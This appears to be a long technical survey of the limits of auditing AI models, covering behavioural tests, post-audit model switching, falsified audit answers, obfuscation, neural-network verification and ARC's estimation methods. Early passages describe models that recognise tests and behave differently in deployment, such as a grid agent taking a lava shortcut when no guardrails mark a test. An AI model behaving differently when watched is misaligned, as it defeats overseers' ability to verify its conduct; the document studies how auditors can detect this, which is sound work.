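Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a companion argument about whether a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in every situation, not only the tested ones. The theorem assumes that the auditor observes behaviour in a finite set of situations, that the possible models include some that can respond to signs of a test, and that two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to the tested situations can tell the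 two models apart.

The conclusion is true, but it is almost the same as the third assumption. The proof doesn't depend on the models' ability to recognise tests, and the same reasoning would show that no finite set of points determines a curve. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and says that behavioural tests remain informative.

The theorem does not consider an auditor who chooses the situations at random after the company has fixed the model. Two models may still agree on every situation drawn. But if they differ in more than $3/n$ of real use, $n$ random draws from real use will expose the difference with at least 95 per cent probability. Like Casper and colleagues' argument about finite testing, the theorem does not rule out claims about rates.

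In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails mark the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts the agent meets in use. An agent could take the safe path when it detects guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. Testing it on a million more layouts with guardrails would not reveal the shortcut, but ten layouts drawn from real use almost certainly would, because the chance that all ten have guardrails is about one in a thousand.

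A second result in the paper is more useful to auditors. It shows that the less information a model has about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and use. In the simplest version, suppose that half of all cases are tests and that nobody who saw what the model sees could tell tests from use with more than 55 per cent accuracy. Then the frequency of any response can differ between the two by at most ten percentage points. Making tests harder to recognise lowers this limit, while adding more tests of the same kind does not. The 55 per cent figure is hard to establish, however, because some models do recognise tests and an auditor may not know which clues they rely on.

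### A company that changes its model

The limits so far apply even if the company doesn't change its model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang consider a company that shows the auditor one model and later switches to another. They assume only that the new model must answer the auditor's original queries as the old one did, because the auditor could repeat those queries.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models the company might use, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and let $\mu(h)$ be the property the auditor is measuring, such as the gap between two groups' selection rates. After the auditor has queried a set of inputs $S$, some models in $\mathcal{H}$ remain consistent with the answers. Call this set $\mathcal{H}(h^*, S)$, where $h^*$ is the model the auditor saw. An estimate $\hat{\mu}$ is *manipulation-proof* to within $\tau$ if

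$$\max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}(h^*, S)} |\mu(h') - \hat{\mu}| \le \tau.$$

The estimate then stays accurate whichever consistent model the company switches to.

This can take far more queries than an ordinary estimate. In Yan and Zhang's example, one group has a single possible applicant, whom every model rejects, and the other has $n$ equally likely applicants, whom a model may accept or reject in any pattern. The gap is therefore the second group's selection rate. About 24 random queries are enough to estimate it to within 0.25 with 90 per cent confidence, however large $n$ is.

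Suppose the tool rejects everyone the auditor asks about. The company can then switch to a model that rejects those same people and accepts everyone else. If the auditor has queried a fraction $q$ of the group, this switch can raise the selection rate from 0 to $1-q$. No single estimate is within 0.25 of both rates until $q$ reaches one half. With a million possible applicants, the auditor would need 500,000 queries instead of 24.

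Querying again later is thus a much better remedy than adding queries at the time of the audit. If the company made the switch after 24 queries, another 24 on fresh random applicants would almost certainly reveal it. The example rules out a certificate that is based on few queries and stays valid without further checks.

The auditor needs fewer queries if the company can use only simple models. Suppose a tool accepts everybody above some cutoff on a scale of 1,000 scores. The auditor can find the cutoff in ten queries by repeatedly halving the range, and the company can't move it afterward without contradicting an earlier answer. Similar methods work for tools that add up a weighted score from $d$ features. For well-behaved populations, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to $d$ and only with the logarithm of the required precision. For model classes in general, Yan and Zhang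 describe the best strategy that uses no randomness, but show that even approximating the number of queries it needs is computationally intractable under a standard assumption.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) answer a question that Yan and Zhang left open and extend it to more than two groups. Their bounds on the number of queries depend on how finely the possible models can vary in their comparisons between groups, so an auditor need not reconstruct the whole model. They also allow for the company falsifying answers during the audit, provided the chance that it corrupts any one comparison stays below one half, but a company that controls its own server has no particular reason to respect that limit.

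#### Flexible models

Many modern models are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of answers, as in Yan and Zhang's example. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that clever questioning is then useless. If the auditor has queried a share $a_1$ of one group and $a_0$ of the other, the gaps that the company can still produce span a range of exactly

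$$2 - (a_1 + a_0).$$

The gap between two groups' selection rates lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2. Querying 10 per cent of each group reduces that range only to 1.8. The remaining range depends on how many people the auditor asks about, not on which ones, so no strategy does better than random sampling. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses faces the same limit, because they have to allow for every pattern.

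Not all real models are this hard to audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and their co-authors tested four families of models on three datasets, with queries covering 10 per cent of each dataset. On two of the datasets, the most flexible versions left a range of almost 2. In most cases, a company that chose the most manipulable version in a family over the most accurate one would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. But on the two larger datasets, the versions that predicted best on new data left hardly any room for manipulation. A company that only wants good predictions may therefore be easy to audit, as long as the auditor knows which class of models it uses.

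Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access or require certificates that are easy to verify. The second suggestion fits the problem better, because even an auditor who has read the weights needs a way to ensure that the company still gives customers the same model next month.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage a switch can do after an audit of a given size. They assume a fixed list of people and a company that can use any pattern of decisions. To widen the gap, the company would accept the people it had rejected in the favoured group and reject those it had accepted in the other group. Let $N$ be the number of such people, $B$ the number of people the auditor can check and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Even if the auditor chooses whom to check as well as possible, the company can increase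 the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

whenever $N$ is larger than $B$. If the groups are equal in size, this is exactly how much it can increase the gap.

If a tool accepts 600 people from one group of 1,000 and 500 from another, then $N$ is $400 + 500 = 900$. If an auditor checks 200 people, the gap in acceptance rates can still grow from 0.1 to 0.8. Ruling out any increase would take 900 checks, nearly half of the 2,000 people. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller changes than the formula gives, because those models could not produce every pattern of decisions. Larger audits reduced the scope for manipulation but did not eliminate it.

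### Hiding the questions from the company

A company can also cheat during the audit if it recognises the auditor's questions. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and shows that a company may need to falsify only a few answers to pass a fairness audit. With 400 queries split equally between two groups, it can hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers.

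One defence is to hide from the company which answers the auditor will check. The company and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate inputs, and the company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then fetches the answers to a random subset by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones, so the company can't alter only those answers. The auditor also includes some "canaries", inputs for which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps from having used the public service, so that a false answer to one exposes the company.

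In simulations on three datasets, the company tried to hide half of its gap. Hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. For racial disparities in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the chance rose from 68 to 90 per cent with 50 canaries. For HateDay, a collection of social media posts in which one language group was very small, it rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

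The doubling depends largely on the set-up. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will sample, it needs a safety margin to be 80 per cent sure of passing. In all seven test cases, the margin was so large that the simulated company erased its whole gap instead of half of it, and so changed about twice the share of answers. A company willing to take more risk could reduce the gap on the candidate set exactly to the permitted limit. It would pass about half the time and change no larger a share of its answers than in an ordinary audit, so the auditor would be no more likely to catch it with the canaries.

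More canaries raise the chance of detection, provided the company can't recognise them. But the company knows the whole candidate set, and Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that it could alter its answers across that set to look fair. The method also doesn't stop a company from switching models after the audit. To detect a switch, the auditor would have to query the service that customers use, again without the company recognising the questions.

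## What access to code and weights adds in theory, and where it stops

An auditor who holds the weights can run the model in private, so the company can't recognise the questions or falsify the answers. This removes some of the limits on querying, though the company could still serve customers a different model next month. Running the model in private doesn't settle whether reading a program reveals anything that running it would not. Results about the medical board's framework and results in cryptography suggest different answers, because the board wants to know whether predictions match reality, while cryptographers study what a reader can learn about the program itself.

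### Tests that read the code

At the code-access level, a distinguisher receives an individual $i$, an outcome, and a string $\langle\tilde{p}\rangle$ that describes the whole model. The model has outcome indistinguishability if, for every distinguisher $A$ in the class,

$$\left|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i, \langle\tilde{p}\rangle) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i, \langle\tilde{p}\rangle) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

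A query counts as one step, but when an auditor runs the model from its code, every step of the run counts. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the size of the tests depend on both the length $n$ of the model's description and the number of bits $d$ that describe an individual.

In the most generous case, a test may take up to $(d+n)^k$ steps for some fixed $k$. It could then run the model many times and also analyse how the program works. Dwork and colleagues prove that for any reality, however complicated, some model of size

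$$d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$$

still passes every such test.

The model is built with the same correction procedure as for records and query audits. Each correction becomes part of the model and contains a test that may be much larger than the previous version. If tests can be as large as the square of the model's size, each round roughly squares that size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ there may be 33 rounds, and squaring a number 33 times raises it to the power $2^{33}$, or about 8.6 billion. The resulting bound on the model's size is far too large to describe anything a company could build, but it doesn't depend on how complicated reality is.

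Dwork and colleagues prove no separate lower bound for code access. The clique result carries over, because an auditor with the code and enough computing power can answer their own queries. So a passing model may need a size of $d$ to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, but never more than the doubly exponential bound above. Neither result shows that reading the code would catch a small model that queries miss. Later work by Dwork and Tankala, which builds on the same construction, doesn't show this either, and the question appears to be open.

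In one version of the question, there can be no gap between query access and code access. Once the company has fixed its model, the code is a fixed string, so for any test that reads the code, there is another test with that string built in. The second test gives the same answers, is no larger, and needs no access to the model. A model that passes every query test of a given size, including tests that make no queries, therefore also passes every code test of that size. The upper bound for code access is so much higher because Dwork and colleagues allow larger tests at that level. A gap could still exist for auditors who are restricted to a particular list of tests or who have to find their own.

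The code helps the auditor find the right test. The test with the description built in exists whether or not the auditor has the code, but without the code the auditor has no practical way to write it down. If the description is a billion bits long, the auditor would have to choose among $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings. An auditor with the code can insert the right one, and might then need only a few hundred fresh records to detect an error.

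### Auditors with small budgets

The size a model needs to pass a code audit depends mainly on how the auditor's computing power compares with the model's size. Dwork and colleagues give bounds for three cases. In these bounds, $s$ is the part of the auditor's budget that doesn't depend on the model.

| What the auditor can afford | Size of some model that passes |
|---|---|
| Far fewer steps than the model has operations | $O(s \cdot \varepsilon^{-2/(1-\delta)})$ |
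| Running the model about $q$ times | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, times overheads for encoding and decoding the model |
| Any fixed power of the description's length | $s^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

In the first case, a test may have size at most

$$s + \left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{\delta}, \qquad 0 \le \delta < 1.$$

A model with $w$ operations takes roughly $w \log w$ bits to describe, so $n/\log n$ is about $w$. With $\delta = 1/2$, the auditor gets about $\sqrt{w}$ extra steps, or about a million for a model with $10^{12}$ operations.

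For comparison, some model of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ passes every records test of size $s$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and ignoring constants, the factor multiplying $s$ is 400 for a records audit and 160,000 for a code audit with $\delta = 1/2$. The code audit's factor is close to 400 when $\delta$ is near zero and about $10^{26}$ when $\delta$ is 0.9. A model therefore needs to be only a little larger to pass a code audit than to pass a records audit, but only if the auditor's budget is well below the model's size.

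The proof again works by adding up how much each correction increases the model's size. When tests have a fixed size, each round adds the same amount, so the model's size grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When tests may grow with the square root of the model's size, the model's size grows in proportion to the square of the number of rounds.

An auditor in this position may not even be able to compute the prediction for the patient in the file. Giving the auditor the prediction along with the file doesn't change the bound, because the construction can reuse the current model's output.

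With a small computing budget, an auditor may do better with queries than with the code. In the clique example, some model with about $10^{15}$ operations passed every records test of $10^9$ steps but failed a query test of the same length, assuming that counting ten-cliques is slow. Some model of about the same size also passes every code test of $10^9$ steps, and it fails a query test for the same reason. The query auditor has the advantage because someone else runs the model, so the model's operations don't count toward the auditor's budget.

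A regulator that gives an auditor the weights without the means to run them may thus give less than an ordinary interface would. In a dense neural network, each prediction uses every weight, so an auditor without enough compute for a single run can't read all the weights either. The European Commission's rules sensibly let a request for access cover the hosting infrastructure as well as the weights. The second row of the table covers an auditor who can run the network several times, and the bound there is close to the one for queries.

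These bounds concern whether predictions match outcomes. An auditor can sometimes verify other claims by briefly reading the code, such as that a hiring tool never reads the field for the applicant's sex. An auditor who could only query the tool, and knew nothing else about it, would have to try every possible application with each entry in that field to prove that the field never affects a decision.

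### Small models that fool larger tests

Since a test can have the model's code built in, Dwork and Tankala restate the theorem about code access as one about size alone. The result is their theorem about supersimulators, small models that fool tests much larger than themselves. Dwork and Tankala note that the earlier theorem already implied that supersimulators exist, although nobody had pointed this out.

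The result is surprising because earlier proofs seemed to rule it out. Whether it holds depends on whether one chooses the process or the size first.

- *Ordinary simulators*: for every process and every size $s$, some model of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ fools all tests of size $s$.
- *Supersimulators*: for every process there is some size $s$, below a limit that doesn't depend on the process, at which a model of size $s$ fools all tests of size $s^k$.

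Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan had shown that the stronger guarantee can't hold at every size. Their counterexample fixes the model's size first and then picks a process slightly too complicated for it. For individuals described by 1,000 bits, the process takes roughly 1,000 times as many operations as the model, and nothing of the model's size can distinguish its outcomes from random ones. A test large enough to compute the process can check whether the outcome in a file is correct. It answers 1 on all the real files but on only about half of the simulated ones, so the model fails.

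This process is a counterexample for models of a given size, but a model large enough to compute it would pass. The counterexample therefore fails if the process must be named before the company chooses the size of its model. A later proof that a model has to be about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as large as the tests doesn't apply either, because it covers only models that use the tests as sealed components.

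To see why a good size must exist, suppose tests may be as large as the square of the model's size, and the first model has 1,000 operations. If it fails a test, that test is used to correct it, and the corrected model has roughly a million operations. Further failures produce models of about $10^{12}$ operations, then $10^{24}$, and so on. As before, every failure brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ there can be at most 33 failures, and one of the first 34 models passes.

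Real computers can handle only the first three, or perhaps four, of these sizes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a company could build a supersimulator for a given process. The company's prospects improve if the auditor is less strict and ignores advantages below 0.3, because then at most three models can fail and one of the first four passes.

Dwork and Tankala compare this reasoning with a result about neural networks. Choosing the network with the lowest squared error among all those of a given size automatically produces multicalibration, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. Their number is limited because there, too, the error can't drop substantially at very many sizes.

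If the process is simple, the model that passes may also be accurate. But if no polynomial-size program can approximate the process, some polynomial-size model still passes all the tests, including those with its code built in, even though it must be wrong about many individuals. An auditor with a polynomially larger budget could inspect the model fully and still not detect these errors.

This can happen even when the model is easy to understand. In the earlier example, two groups had opposite outcomes but no efficient computation could tell them apart, and the program that passes every efficient test is a single line that returns 0.5. An auditor can understand that program completely and still be unable to show that it is wrong about anyone, because that would require telling the two groups apart.

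Access to the true probabilities would remove the difficulty. Dwork and colleagues consider tests that take a real outcome, together with either the true probability or the model's prediction, and are used to distinguish the two cases. Even very simple tests of this kind pass only models whose predictions are close to the true probabilities. No company or regulator can arrange such an audit, because nobody observes those probabilities. An auditor who suspects this kind of error would do better to ask for more informative patient files than for deeper access to the program.

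### What code reveals and queries do not

When the question is about the program itself, reading the code can reveal much more than querying. Suppose a tax office says it chooses people for inspection by lottery, but its program computes each choice from the person's tax number and a secret key, using a *pseudorandom function*. An auditor who can only query the program cannot feasibly distinguish its choices from a coin toss for each person. But anyone who finds the key in the program can work out who will be inspected.

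The tax office might try to hide the key by rewriting the program. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. The strongest form, *virtual black-box* obfuscation, requires that someone with only query access could learn anything an efficient reader can learn from the rewritten program. If this were possible for every program, a company could hand over its code without revealing more than it does through an interface, and so could make white-box access worth no more than black-box access.

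*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no obfuscator can ensure, for all programs, that the code reveals nothing more than running the program would. A simplified version of its example is a program with two modes that contains a long secret password, a secret reply and a secret message.

1. Given a string, it returns the secret reply if the string is the password, and 0 otherwise.
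2. Given another program, it runs that program on the password, and reveals the message if the result is the secret reply.

Anyone who holds the code can give the program a copy of itself. The copy returns the secret reply when it runs on the password, so the program reveals the message. Rewriting the code makes no difference, because the reader only has to run it and needn't understand it. Someone limited to queries has no copy to submit and would have to guess the password or the reply. If each is 128 bits long, the chance of success is negligible for any feasible number of queries. (A circuit with a fixed input length can't take its own full description as input, so the version for circuits needs more cryptography.)

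No feasible amount of querying can replace the code here, but the program was designed only to show this. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) call such examples contrived in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*. They prove that if the person reading the code also has some outside information, the code reveals more than queries can for every family of functions whose answers look sufficiently random. This includes all pseudorandom functions and many programs for encryption and digital signatures.

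One of their proofs uses a message locked by *witness encryption*, which lets anyone who knows a solution to a stated problem open the message. Here the problem is to produce a short program that gives the function's answers on a chosen set of inputs. Suppose the obfuscated program is a million bits long and the set contains ten million inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. Someone who holds the code already has a short enough program and can open the message. Someone with query access can collect all ten million answers, but if the answers look random, they can't compress them into a million-bit program, so they can't open the message.

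Bitansky and colleagues assume that witness encryption exists. Their theorem also requires a locked message prepared for that particular function, which is very different from the documents auditors usually receive. In a second version of the theorem, the outside information depends only on the publicly known family of functions, but this version needs a stronger assumption about obfuscation.

Cryptographers have achieved virtual black-box obfuscation for some programs, most of them simple. An efficient reader learns no more from the obfuscated code of these programs than from queries. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it was still not well understood which programs can be obfuscated this way. No general theorem therefore establishes how much an auditor would gain from the code of a program such as a court's risk score. The results do refute a company's claim that an auditor can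 never learn more from code than from queries.

### Programs that behave alike

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a weaker goal, and it limits what code can reveal. If two programs are the same size and give the same answer to every input, and an obfuscator of this kind rewrites one of them, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it rewrote.

Suppose two hiring tools make identical decisions on every possible application, but one looks up each applicant's ethnicity and discards the result, while the other never looks it up. The company pads the shorter program to the length of the longer and obfuscates whichever one it uses. An auditor with the complete obfuscated code can still run it and measure selection rates, but can't determine whether the original program looked up ethnicity.

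This affects claims about how a program reaches its answers, but not claims about the tool's decisions, since both tools make the same ones. Checking how a program reaches its answers is one of the main reasons for wanting white-box access. If a law forbids a company from processing data on ethnicity at all, an auditor can't certify compliance from code that the company may have obfuscated in this way. The same applies to a claim that a chatbot forms no internal estimate of its users' politics, if another program could give the same replies without one.

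Indistinguishability obfuscation hides as much as any obfuscator can, apart from the effect of differences in program length. Suppose some other method turns a program $P$ into an equivalent program $Q$ that conceals a certain fact about $P$. We can pad both to the same length and apply indistinguishability obfuscation to each. The obfuscated $Q$ can't reveal the fact, because anyone holding $Q$ could have run the obfuscator on it. No efficient reader can tell the obfuscated $P$ from the obfuscated $Q$, so the obfuscated $P$ doesn't reveal the fact either. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Barak and colleagues, because no program equivalent to theirs conceals its message.

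Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method for obfuscating all circuits in 2013. In *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2017) judged methods of this type too inefficient to use and found that they applied to circuits and other mathematical models of computation, not to ordinary software. Commercial obfuscation tools worked on ordinary software but offered no guarantee of security, and one attack recovered a significant part of the original names and labels from disguised Android apps. An auditor who received disguised code in 2017 could therefore probably still analyze it, though slowly.

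Theorists have also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient examination can detect certain deliberately planted flaws, even with the complete weights.

All these limits on reading concern programs that somebody has deliberately disguised or tampered with, and auditors can learn a good deal from the weights of models that nobody has disguised. Where disguise is a real possibility, an auditor can ask for the original program and records of how the company built it. The auditor must then confirm that these records belong to the model the company runs, which the code alone may not show.

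## Calculating and proving behaviour from the weights

An auditor who holds a model's weights, in a form that nobody has disguised, can sometimes calculate what the model will do without running it. Take a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1:

$$f(x, y) = 1000 \cdot \max(0,\; x + y - 1.999).$$

The network's one hidden neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network therefore outputs 0 except in a triangle in one corner of the square, with an area of $0.001^2/2$, or five in ten million. If an auditor sends 10,000 random queries, the chance that all of them miss the triangle is about 99.5 per cent. By the 3/n rule, the auditor needs about six million queries for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it.

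In the formula, both inputs have positive weights, so the output reaches its maximum of 1 when $x$ and $y$ are both 1. The graph over the triangle is a pyramid of height 1, so the average output is a third of the triangle's area, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

An auditor who can only query the network might find the peak by trying the corners, but couldn't rule out an equally narrow spike elsewhere, such as near (0.4, 0.7). Access to the weights lets the auditor prove that this network has no such spike.

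### Proving that a failure does not exist

Formal verification extends this reasoning to larger networks. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find one that violates it. A typical condition is that changing every pixel of a particular photograph by up to 1/255 of the brightness range never changes the label.

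Most verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. In the example, $x + y - 1.999$ lies between −1.999 and 0.001, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.001 and the network's between 0 and 1, which proves the maximum in one pass. Bounds become too loose when several neurons depend on the same inputs. Consider $\max(0, x-y) + \max(0, y-x)$. Each term can reach 1, which gives a bound of 2, but the terms are never both positive, so the true maximum is 1. The verifier can fix this by treating $x \ge y$ and $x < y$ separately, since one of the terms is zero in each case. But every split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 30 neurons could produce a billion.

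No known method avoids this growth for all networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe an annual contest between verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One of its sets of tasks shows why the growth is hard to avoid. It turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks with a single hidden layer. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means making each variable true (1) or false (0) so that every three-part condition in a list holds. A neuron can check one condition. For "a or b or not c", it computes $\max(0, c - a - b)$, which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other neurons exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Some input then produces the required output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible.

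Verifiers do much better on the networks people give them in practice. At the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition had 30 sets of tasks that year, up from 25 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). However, a set enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on an arbitrary network.

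The largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, used in 18 of the tasks. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two networks in the contest's set of transformer image classifiers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because the number of inputs that vary also matters. Some image-generating networks in the contest had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs to vary.

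A more accurate model may be harder to certify. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks that classify small images and were trained in a way that makes verification easier. The first labelled 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0 per cent kept their correct label under any pixel change of up to 2/255. The second, wider network labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3 per cent. For 14 per cent of the images, the verifier had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

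For language, the auditor also has to state the condition to be proved mathematically. One set of tasks uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew a box around their numerical codes and set verifiers the task of proving that every point in the box gets the same label. A proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box or the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. Nobody has a formula for "a harmful reply" that an auditor could give to a verifier, and more computing power won't produce one.

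Verifiers also contain bugs. The winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the runner-up gave none, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Many verifiers model networks as using exact arithmetic, but real networks round at every step, which can change the result in borderline cases. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor who certifies a claim this way should list the verifier's correctness among the assumptions.

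### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

The proofs about photographs cover small regions around particular inputs. A proof about accuracy over all inputs is usually much longer, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding how a model works can shorten it. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible sequences are few enough to check every one, and the models were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average.

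Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One of their proofs uses these facts to check only sequences with at most three different numbers and deduce a bound for the rest. Shorter proofs rely on more of this explanation of how the models work.

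| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first. Its guarantee is lower because the explanation leaves out small things that each part of the network does, and the proof has to cover the case where these combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these worst-case errors as a major obstacle to proofs for larger models.

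The guarantee from these proofs holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only makes the guaranteed number low. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations that come from elsewhere. An auditor could apply it to a company's own account of its model without having to trust the account.

Sampling is still the better way to measure ordinary accuracy. Testing ten thousand random sequences would give these models' accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, with a small chance of error. A proof removes that chance, but a guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows failures on almost one sequence in twenty. It therefore can't rule out rare failures, which are the main reason to want something better than sampling.

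### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives up certainty and looks for estimates that are more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. In May 2026, its researchers published a method for networks with random weights, as networks have before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers networks in which every layer has the same number of neurons, $n$, called the width. The method estimates a network's average output over inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution.

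The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network instead of following individual inputs.

1. The inputs to each first-layer neuron are weighted sums of normal variables, so they are also normal, with a spread that depends only on the weights.
2. A formula converts this into the neuron's average output. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$.
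3. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many of these outputs. In a wide network the sum is close to normal, and further terms correct for the difference.
4. The calculation repeats for each layer until it reaches the output.

The correction terms are called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from normal. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ makes the mean squared error shrink in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows, but each additional order requires more computation.

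For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than random sampling, once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs, but they also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations rather than running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

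The advantage is larger for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeded a high threshold, using as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need. An auditor who ran that many samples and saw none cross the threshold could rule out only rates above about one in 1,900. The new method estimated rates near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. But this accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, so it doesn't certify anything about a particular network, let alone one chosen to mislead the auditor.

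ARC says its methods break down as networks get deeper, and it set up a public contest to improve them. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, even though contestants had the weights. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's summary of published entries, cites a measurement in which the third-order method's advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, partly to give ARC's approach a better chance.

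#### The distance from trained models

Training makes the problem much harder. The method works on random networks because the lowest-order corrections are the largest. In a trained network, particular higher-order corrections can matter more, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how early this work is. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers calculated from its weights that it fails on about one list in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure. They believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out what several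 of its neurons do but could not use this to estimate its accuracy well. They would consider an estimate as good as random sampling's a major breakthrough.

Less ambitious methods already help with somewhat larger models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier experiments with small language models, reports that white-box methods beat naive sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. ARC's best estimators still used samples, but drew them mostly from inputs likely to produce the rare output and corrected for the bias. For auditing real models, combining the weights with well-chosen samples looks more promising in the near term than avoiding samples altogether.

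### A conjecture about training records

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate its behaviour at least as well as any other method, if it is also given the history of how training or some other process selected the weights. If so, one could, for instance, estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy, without having them play.

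ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more precise version in which the rival method is random sampling. Suppose a training procedure turns a random seed $s$ into a model $M_s$. A second procedure observes the training and writes an "explanation", in roughly the same time that training takes. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a human. An estimator $G$ then receives the weights, the explanation and a context $c$, such as the opening part of an input, and estimates the model's average output over the remaining part, $x$. The conjecture is that some estimator of this kind takes no longer than running the model on about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and satisfies

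$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\left[\left(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M_s(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_s(c,x)]\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error from using $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The context $c$ is included because, if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply state it.

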